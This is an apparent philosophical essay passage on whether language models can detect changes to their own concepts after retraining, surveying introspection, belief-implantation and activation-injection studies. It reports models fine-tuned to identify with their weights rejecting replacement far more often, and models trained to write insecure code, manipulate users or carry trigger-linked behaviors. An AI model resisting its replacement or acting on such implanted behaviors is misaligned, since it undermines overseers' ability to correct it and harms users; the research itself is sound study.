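*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' statements about their own behavior are mostly true of AI assistants in general. Fine-tuning models on records of what they had done improved their self-descriptions only narrowly, and it also changed the behavior the records described.

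### Is there a continuing subject?

Boghossian's argument is about one person at two times. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject* (2025), denies that language models have a subject that persists like this, and concludes that they cannot introspect. She draws on Derek Parfit, who held that a person persists through psychological connections, such as memories and lasting beliefs, if these have the right kind of cause. In a conversation with a chatbot, she argues, the only such continuity is a written record that the system rereads at every step. Following Jonathan Birch, she adds that successive steps may run in different data centers.

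Her argument is about conversations rather than updates, and there is arguably more continuity between checkpoints than she allows, because training preserves many stable dispositions from one set of weights to the next. But the same weights can run thousands of conversations at once, so they don't identify a single subject. The arithmetic that Nutter and colleagues used makes the difficulty worse, because it gave their later checkpoint a belief from training that a different checkpoint had undergone. Zakharova reports Gareth Evans's view that an apparent memory derived from someone else's past is only a quasi-memory, and a belief acquired by addition seems similar.

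A model's own answer about what persists through retraining is not good evidence, because a fairly small amount of training can teach it either of two conflicting answers. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) describes several things that a model's "I" could refer to, including its weights and its whole family of checkpoints. Any update to a model produces a different individual if "I" refers to the weights, but leaves "I" unchanged if it refers to the family. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five models on 1,200 short dialogues for each conception, and the models then acted accordingly. For example, models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace those weights 45 percentage points more often than before.

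If Zakharova is right, the memory argument fails at its first premise, because the later checkpoint and the earlier one are different individuals. The later one's ignorance of what the earlier one was thinking is no evidence that the earlier one did not know it, just as a stranger's ignorance of what Sally was thinking at twenty is no evidence that she did not know it. The later checkpoint can still misread the earlier one's notes, as anyone can misread someone else's.

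The inference argument needs only a reasoner who combines an old premise with a new one, not a subject who lasts from one checkpoint to the next. Zakharova concedes that someone might believe in a subject that exists only for a single forward pass, the computation that produces one word or piece of a word. On that view, a long argument would have no single author, but it could still contain an equivocation, just as a proof could if several mathematicians took turns writing it.

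### A debt of two billion

Suppose the debt belongs to a country of 50 million people. The earlier checkpoint's note contains the sentence "The debt is two billion", in pounds, and the later checkpoint has to work out how much this is per person. It reasons:

1. The debt is two billion pounds.
2. Two billion pounds divided among 50 million people is £40 each.
3. So the debt is £40 per person.

The first premise is true in the earlier checkpoint's sense and the second in the later one's, since (2 × 10^9) ÷ (5 × 10^7) = 40. But the debt is 2 × 10^12 pounds, so the answer should have been £40,000, which is (2 × 10^12) ÷ (5 × 10^7).

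Where the fault lies depends on what "billion" means in each premise, as it did in Peter's reasoning about Pavarotti:

| Interpretation | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each premise keeps its own sense | True | True | No |
| Both take the later sense | False | True | Yes |
| Both take the earlier sense | True | False | Yes |

The conclusion is too small by a factor of a thousand in every row, but only the first row involves an equivocation. In the second, the later checkpoint misread the note and so started from a false premise.

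Inspecting the form of the argument cannot reveal the error. If we write *B* for "two billion pounds", the argument is that the debt is *B*, that *B* divided among 50 million people is £40 each, and that the debt is therefore £40 per person. A proof checker would accept this step because the same symbol appears in both premises. It cannot detect that the symbol stood for a different number when someone wrote the note. Repeating the calculation won't help either, since the later checkpoint will get £40 again.

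Other information could expose the error. Suppose the note also gives the interest, at 4 percent, as £80,000 million a year. Four percent of 2 × 10^9 is only £80 million, so something must be wrong. A table listing the debt as 2,000,000 under "£ million" would also help. The word "pounds" would not, because it fits either number. Another figure in billions from the same note would not help either, because interest of "0.08 billion" is 4 percent of two billion whichever sense of "billion" the note uses.

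A date might help, but only if the later checkpoint can connect a British note from 1965 with the older use of the word. Even an obvious discrepancy would not show that a word had changed meaning, because models make mistakes of scale anyway. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, found error rates of up to 20 percent when Llama 3.1 8B translated numbers with large units such as "billion" between Chinese and English.

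### Conflicting beliefs and equivocation

The debt also suggests sorting experiments on how models reason after an edit by whether the model has conflicting beliefs or equivocates. At least one of the conflicting beliefs must be false, whereas a model that equivocates can reach a false conclusion even when all its premises are true, each in its own sense.

Most of the experiments have found conflicts. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on new facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time. Shi then asked questions that combined a new fact with something the models already knew, such as who is the head of state of the person's country of citizenship. On 213 such questions, the models were right only about 30 percent of the time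 when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, although they knew 86 to 91 percent of the second facts when asked about them separately.

Part of this failure is unrelated to the edit, because the models scored only 51 to 54 percent on the same chains of questions with their original facts. But Shi also found that the edit had not reached the part of the models' computation where it was needed. In one of them, the internal state for "the country she is a citizen of" was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62 percent of the questions examined. When Shi added a training target that moved this state towards the model's own state for the new country, accuracy on the combined questions rose to between 62 and 71 percent.

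A model in this condition uses the new fact for one purpose and the old one for another. The old and new answers cannot both be right, because "Japan" and "citizen" still mean what they did before.

Fine-tuning on varied documents spreads a new belief further. *Believe It or Not* implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It then tested the model on tasks that involved the fact only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually relied on the false fact unless the fact was wildly implausible. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model contradicted itself about gravity while using the same concept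 of gravity in both tasks.

Experiments on redefined words come closer to equivocation. Models can often follow a new meaning when the prompt states it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), telling a model that "letter" means mouse raised the probability that it would continue "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter" from 0 to 59 percent. But nobody has told the later checkpoint about the older meaning of "billion".

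*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tests models in that position. In one example, a contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names on a certain list, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. A model that saw only the reporting clause wrongly concluded that the distributor had to report the use of a similar name that was not on the list. The clause is true under the contract's definition, and what the model has learned about trademarks in general may also be true, but combining the two led to a false conclusion.

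For a more controlled test, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and asked multiple-choice questions without supplying the definitions:

| Kind of word | Errors by DeepSeek V4 Flash | Errors by GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Familiar words with new meanings caused more errors than words the models had never seen, presumably because an unfamiliar word is less likely to suggest a wrong answer. Many of the errors also recurred. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong at first, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts.

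Models drafted most of the questions and answers, and some were faulty. Two other models checked 20 of the invented-vocabulary questions, and both agreed with the official answer on 18. Also, the models that took the test had not been retrained. The writer and the reader only used a word differently, as the two checkpoints do. To test retraining itself, researchers could have a checkpoint write notes, train it to use a common word in a new sense, and then ask it about the notes.

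Wu and Xiao also compared two ways of repairing the errors. Supplying the source's definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70 to 97 percent. Having the model write its own explanation of each word, without seeing the source, raised accuracy only to 71 percent, because the explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right answers wrong.

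## Whether a model could detect a change in its own concepts

A retrained checkpoint would be less likely to misread "two billion" in an old note if it could tell that its use of "billion" had changed. Training a model to use the word for a different number changes the weights, so there is something to detect. But externalists think that a word's reference can also change without leaving a trace in the weights, and then nothing the model reported about itself could reveal the change.

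### Identical weights give identical reports

A model's report about itself is a piece of output like any other. It depends on the weights, the input and, if the program chooses among likely words at random, the random numbers:

*report = F(weights, input, random numbers)*

The copies trained on matching text on Earth and Twin Earth have the same weights. Suppose someone on each planet types, "Has your word 'water' changed its meaning since your last training?" Given the same random numbers, the copies produce the same answer. But if the copy on Twin Earth has trained on enough text about twater for the meaning of its word "water" to change, "No" is correct on Earth and incorrect on Twin Earth.

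Random answers don't help. Suppose there are 50 copies on each planet, and each answers "Yes" with probability *p*. On average, 50*p* of the copies on Twin Earth and 50(1 − *p*) of the copies on Earth will be right. The expected total is always 50 out of 100, the same as tossing a coin. A different prompt might change *p* but not the total, as long as every copy gets the same prompt.

Anything the copies compute before they answer will also match, including any long chains of reasoning they write out. An engineer who inspected every weight in both copies could not tell which was which, because the copies differ only in where their training text came from.

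The sentence "By 'water' I mean water" is nevertheless true of each copy, because the word refers to the same thing inside and outside the quotation marks: water on Earth and twater on Twin Earth. If models have thoughts, such a report resembles Burge's self-verifying judgments, and it would be true even immediately after a switch.

A model can be wrong about whether its concepts have changed. When it says "'Water' means what it meant before my last training," it uses the word in its present sense, but whether the report is true also depends on the word's earlier sense. Both copies can therefore be right about what they mean now, although neither can tell whether it has switched. People are no better off, since Oscar and Twin Oscar would also give matching answers to matching questions.

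However, "By 'water' I mean water" is not much use to anyone else. If a technician mixed up the hard drives holding the two copies, she could not tell which was which by asking each copy what it meant by "water".

### Accurate reports and introspection

Ordinary training changes a model's weights, and the model's reports about itself may then change as well. But a different report doesn't show that the model has detected a change. The retrained checkpoint computes everything with its new weights and normally has no access to the old ones. The model could therefore describe itself correctly before and after training without detecting any difference, just as a bathroom scale can give the right reading every week without tracking whether anyone has gained weight.

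A model could also be right about itself for the wrong reason. It might say it is cautious because its training text describes chatbots that way, and happen to be cautious. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore set two requirements for introspection. A self-report must be accurate (faithfulness), and the process it describes must cause the report (grounding). Grounding is close to Gibbons's requirement that Sally's thought produce her belief about that thought.

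Researchers tested this by fine-tuning the model Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. They randomly chose how much each character cared about five features, such as noise and price. The training examples showed only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much each feature had mattered.

At an early checkpoint, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its own choices. By a checkpoint three times as far into training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. So for a while the model had new preferences that it could not describe well, and anyone relying on its self-descriptions would have missed most of the change.

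To look for grounding, the researchers estimated which of the trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of estimates was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. Some accurate models scored about the same as some inaccurate ones, so the measure cannot be used to certify any one model's reports. The accurate models described only their present preferences, and the researchers did not ask them how those preferences had changed.

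### Describing a new behavior

An earlier experiment tested whether a model's predictions about itself change when its behavior changes. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained GPT-4o to answer questions about its own responses, such as what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be. Its accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o's own responses. On other prompts where this fine-tuning changed its responses, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent.

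A model's predictions of its own behavior seem to draw on something that training examples alone don't supply. When Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B's behavior, it was right 31.8 percent of the time, whereas Llama 70B was right about itself 48.5 percent of the time.

They suggest that a model may work out its response internally and then pick out, say, the second character. If so, the prediction contains the response much as Burge's judgment contains a thought, and it keeps up with changes for the same reason. The model need not notice a change, and nobody asked it whether one had occurred. The model also had to be able to work out the response in one step. Models could not, for example, predict the tone of a movie review they would write.

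Models can sometimes describe broader habits as well. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuned models could describe behavior they had learned only from examples. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that adding a tiny set of trained weights, called an adapter, to a single layer was enough for models to do this. They trained models to take risky bets, write insecure code or trick a user into saying a certain word. The models described their behavior correctly in all the tests about risk, 85 percent of those about code, and 66 and 56 percent of those about the two target words.

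One of the questions about risk began, "We have fine-tuned you to behave in a particular way". Because this wording revealed that the model had changed, the model only had to give the direction of the change, which it could do by reporting its current preferences.

An experiment by Bozoukov and colleagues also supports this reading. They left a model's original weights unchanged and added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. With the right vector, the model described itself much as the fine-tuned model had. The steered model had not been fine-tuned, so its answers could not have come from a record of that training. The answers reflected a present tendency, or perhaps only a greater tendency to produce words like "risk". The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, which is evidence against a general ability to describe the effects of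 training.

Someone who keeps a model's descriptions of its present state can still detect a change by comparing them. DeTure (2026) reports in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* that Vaugrante and colleagues found that models rated themselves as more harmful after training had made them misbehave, and that the ratings shifted back after corrective training. A researcher who saved the ratings could see both changes, but a model with only its current weights would have no earlier rating to compare with the latest one.

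### Asking a model how it has changed

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 models that people had fine-tuned for various purposes and posted online. They tested each one and the model it came from on 1,523 harmful requests. They then asked the fine-tuned models directly whether they had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same in a given category, such as cyberattacks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for fine-tuned models that the researchers had set aside for testing.

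| Method | Models based on Qwen3-14B | Models based on Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9 | 29.4 |
| Guessing at random | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6 | 53.7 |
| Asking with a specially trained adapter | 72.6 | 60.6 |

Without help, the models did worse than random guessing. The adapter helped because Yoshida and colleagues had trained it on other fine-tuned models, using comparisons they had made from outside the models. At each layer, it also received separate inputs from the original weights and from the adjustment that fine-tuning had added, which gave it information about the earlier model that a retrained model normally lacks. Even so, it scored only 7 or 8 points higher than always giving the most common answer would have.

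Adapters do better when the change is simple and resembles those they were trained on. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of fine-tuned models that each brought up a particular topic whenever a secret code appeared. The models' guesses about which topic they had been trained on scored 1.21 on a five-point scale without the adapter and 4.76 with it. But an adapter trained to name topics was almost useless for summarizing news stories that other models had learned.

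In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues found that models rarely described their implanted behaviors without an adapter. The rate stayed below 10 percent even as the models got larger, but with an adapter it reached 77.3 percent in the largest model of one family.

The researchers tried two more behaviors, which the adapters had not learned to report. An adapter reported these 22 and 26 percent of the time if the researchers had added them to the model after training the adapter, but only 8 and 10 percent if the behaviors had been in the model throughout. The adapter may therefore be partly sensitive to departures from the model it was trained on. It would then be a kind of change detector, but it would compare every later checkpoint with that same original model.

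All of these adapters report behavior or newly learned information, and none was trained to report changes in what words mean. Researchers could try fine-tuning many models to use familiar words in new senses, then training an adapter to report the changes. That adapter might learn to report that "billion" is now used for a different number, but it could not learn to tell the copies on Earth and Twin Earth apart.

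### Noticing a change inside

Other experiments test whether a model can detect changes to its activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a steering vector for a concept, such as cats, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was the same with or without the injection, so the model could detect it only from its cached states.

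When simply asked, the model had a 0.3 percent probability of answering "yes" after an injection and a 0.2 percent probability without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9 and 0.8 percent.

Some of the prompts falsely stated that the researchers might have fine-tuned the model's weights towards a concept. An answer counted as accurate if it was "yes" when there had been an injection and "no" when there had not. With the explanatory document, the model was 84 percent accurate under the false description and 70 percent accurate under the true one. Every "yes" to the question about fine-tuning was literally false, because the model's weights had not been changed. The model had responded to a disturbance but could not tell a temporary change in its activations from a change in its weights.

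A model may also be unable to tell what the disturbance was about. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into a larger Qwen model. The model reported an injection in up to 53.9 percent of the trials with coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is.

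Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had better results when they gave their model nine concepts to choose from. In one condition it identified programming 99.9 percent of the time, although it never identified cats or bread. But a steering vector for programming makes a model more likely to mention programming anyway. Lederman and Mahowald think this could explain the correct answers even if the model didn't recognize what the researchers had injected.

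Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect injections as such. In most experiments, the injection is the only unusual event, so a model could succeed just by responding to anything unusual. The researchers added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. Hahami and Sinha (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, also found that injections push small models' answers towards "yes" even when the question has nothing to do with injections.

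Training can improve detection a good deal. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a simple classifier found traces of an injection in every later layer tested, so the model had information it could use to report the injection. After training on 400 injections, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly reported all 100 new injections and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

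I doubt this ability would help a model detect its own retraining. An injection makes the model's activations differ from those its weights would normally produce. Retraining changes what the weights normally produce, so afterwards there may be nothing unusual to detect. Sally is in a similar position after years on Twin Earth, because she is used to twater.

### Descriptions that fit other models as well

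*Strangers to Themselves* concludes that models asked about themselves mostly describe AI assistants in general. It asked twelve models how often they would do various things, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their measured behavior, or 0.24 if they could see the exact test questions. When they saw the same questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers correlated slightly better with their own behavior, at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves correlated better still with a given model's behavior, at 0.35.

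Fine-tuning the models on records of their own behavior also changed that behavior, so when the retrained models described themselves, they partly described how they had behaved before. A person could make the same mistake by relying on an old diary to say what she is like now.

In Binder and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the predictions tended to follow the new behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* offers an explanation. A model can work out its response to one prompt on the spot, but it never computes how often it does something across thousands of situations. Training can only give it a stored answer about that frequency, which may go out of date. If this is right, a model is unlikely to work out on the spot whether its use of "billion" has changed since last year, because the answer depends on what its earlier weights did. It would need a stored record of its old usage.

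More encouragingly, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that the most advanced models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways, though the ability does not carry over easily from one task to another. But even good access to present tendencies would not amount to knowledge of past ones.

Models are also poor at noticing changes to their own written reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited the reasoning of four models and asked the models whether anyone had changed it. Without a warning in the prompt about possible edits, the models did no better than chance. With a warning they did slightly better, but often not significantly so, even when the edit deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's.

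The four models were about as good at spotting edits to other models' reasoning as to their own. When told about an edit, they could often find an inserted irrelevant sentence, but hardly ever a missing or reworded step. Napa and colleagues infer that the models have a general ability to spot oddities and no special familiarity with their own reasoning. A checkpoint reading its predecessor's notes would probably not notice anything odd about "two billion", because the phrase is so ordinary.

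The next table applies Atkinson and colleagues' two requirements to the main results. The judgments about grounding are tentative because most of the experiments did not test for it.

| Experiment | What the model reported on | Did it compare itself with its past? | Accurate? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Behavior | No | Somewhat | Probably |
| Bozoukov and colleagues | Behavior | No; some prompts said that it had changed | Mostly | Unclear |
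| Atkinson and colleagues, later checkpoint | Behavior | No | Yes | Probably |
| Yoshida and colleagues, no adapter | Behavior | The question required it | No | No evidence |
| Yoshida and colleagues, with adapter | Behavior | Yes, using information from the original weights | Somewhat | Partly |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Internal state | Only with an earlier part of the conversation | With the right prompt | Partly; it misidentified the cause |
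| *Strangers to Themselves* | Behavior | No | Barely | Probably not |
| Napa and colleagues | Written reasoning | Only with its reasoning before the edit | Slightly | Probably not |

None of these models detected a change in meaning, and none of the experiments tested for one.

### What a report would have to rule out

Retraining is a realistic possibility for a deployed model, unlike the twin thought for someone who has never left Earth. If models can know anything about themselves, Boghossian's standard seems to require the model to rule out changes that its latest training could easily have made.

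This matters little for a report about the present, such as "By 'billion' I mean a billion". That report passes the tracking test for the same reason that Sally's judgments about her present thoughts do.

A model's claim that "I use 'billion' as I did before my last update" is harder to defend. The model knows this only if it would not have made the claim had the update changed its use of the word. These experiments give no evidence that current models meet this condition.

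A model that reported a change in its concepts would have to rule out other explanations. Something in the prompt might have made its state unusual, as in Singh and colleagues' extra trials, or someone might have disturbed its activations without retraining it. Current models confuse both of these with the changes they are supposed to detect. The model might also be repeating the general fact that developers update their models, and *Strangers to Themselves* gives serious reason to worry about this. Or it might have acquired a new belief about billions while still meaning the same thing by the word, a possibility nobody has tested.

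A model that always denied that its concepts had changed would be wrong whenever they had, like the man whose friend questioned him every year, though it might still impress process reliabilists.

Suppose instead that one update in 200 changed what "billion" meant, and that a model could detect the change as well as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model detected injections when it had the explanatory document. In 10,000 updates, the meaning would change 50 times, and the model would report about 20 of those changes (39.9 percent). It would also report a change after about 80 of the other 9,950 updates (0.8 percent), so only about one in five of its reports would be correct.

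Special training might reduce these errors, as it did for injections. But the detector would be part of the weights, so the next update could damage it. A reliabilist would want to know whether the detector still worked after the kind of training it was supposed to detect, not just when its developers tested it.

### Evidence from outside

Sally could find out about her travels from a passenger list, and a model can similarly use evidence from outside its weights. The simplest kind is dated text. An old British article may show a model that it uses "billion" differently from the article, but not that the model has changed, since it may have used the word for the smaller number from the start.

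A model can learn from release notes that it has been updated. If the notes mention only better coding, they give it no reason to think that "billion" has changed meaning. If they mention only that some words may have changed meaning, the model is like Sally when she learns that she has moved but not when. The most useful notes would describe the new training text and identify who wrote it.

A model's weights may show that it has been fine-tuned. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trained separate networks to read the weights of 4,000 very small language models, half of which the researchers had fine-tuned on Wikipedia after training them on Shakespeare. The best network correctly classified models as fine-tuned or not 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But knowing that a model had been fine-tuned would not reveal which words, if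 any, had changed their meaning.

An earlier checkpoint is better evidence, because someone can give it and the later one the same prompts. Suppose both are given 100 sentences from old newspapers that contain "two billion" and have to write the number in digits. The earlier checkpoint writes a two followed by twelve zeros 90 times, and the later one does so 15 times. That difference would be strong evidence that the model now uses the word differently. If the later training text came from people who use "billion" for a thousand million, the best explanation would be that the word's meaning changed for the model. But if it came from people who use "billion" for a million million and often miscount zeros, the model might just have learned their mistake.

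A model with the right tools can make this kind of comparison itself. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model access to its own weights. It could write code to edit them, read its internal states, and run the edited and unedited versions on the same practice problems with the same random numbers. Its best edit, made without a training algorithm, raised its accuracy on 490 new math problems by 6.6 points.

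Each session left a record of what the model had changed, why, and how the two versions had performed. A model with such a record would not need introspection to detect the edit. But the model that did the editing kept its original weights throughout the session, and the edits affected only the test runs. The edited version would not have access to the record unless someone included it in the prompt.

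Fan and colleagues also gave the model a copy of itself with one block of weights replaced by noise, and told it only that some values were corrupt. The model found the damaged part and repaired it well enough to restore most of the lost accuracy on image tasks. It did this by running tests and examining numbers, as an engineer would with someone else's model.

Someone with a perfect record of edits and tests still could not tell the copies on Earth and Twin Earth apart. To find out that one copy's "water" might refer to twater, they would also have to know where its training text came from and what is in the lakes there.
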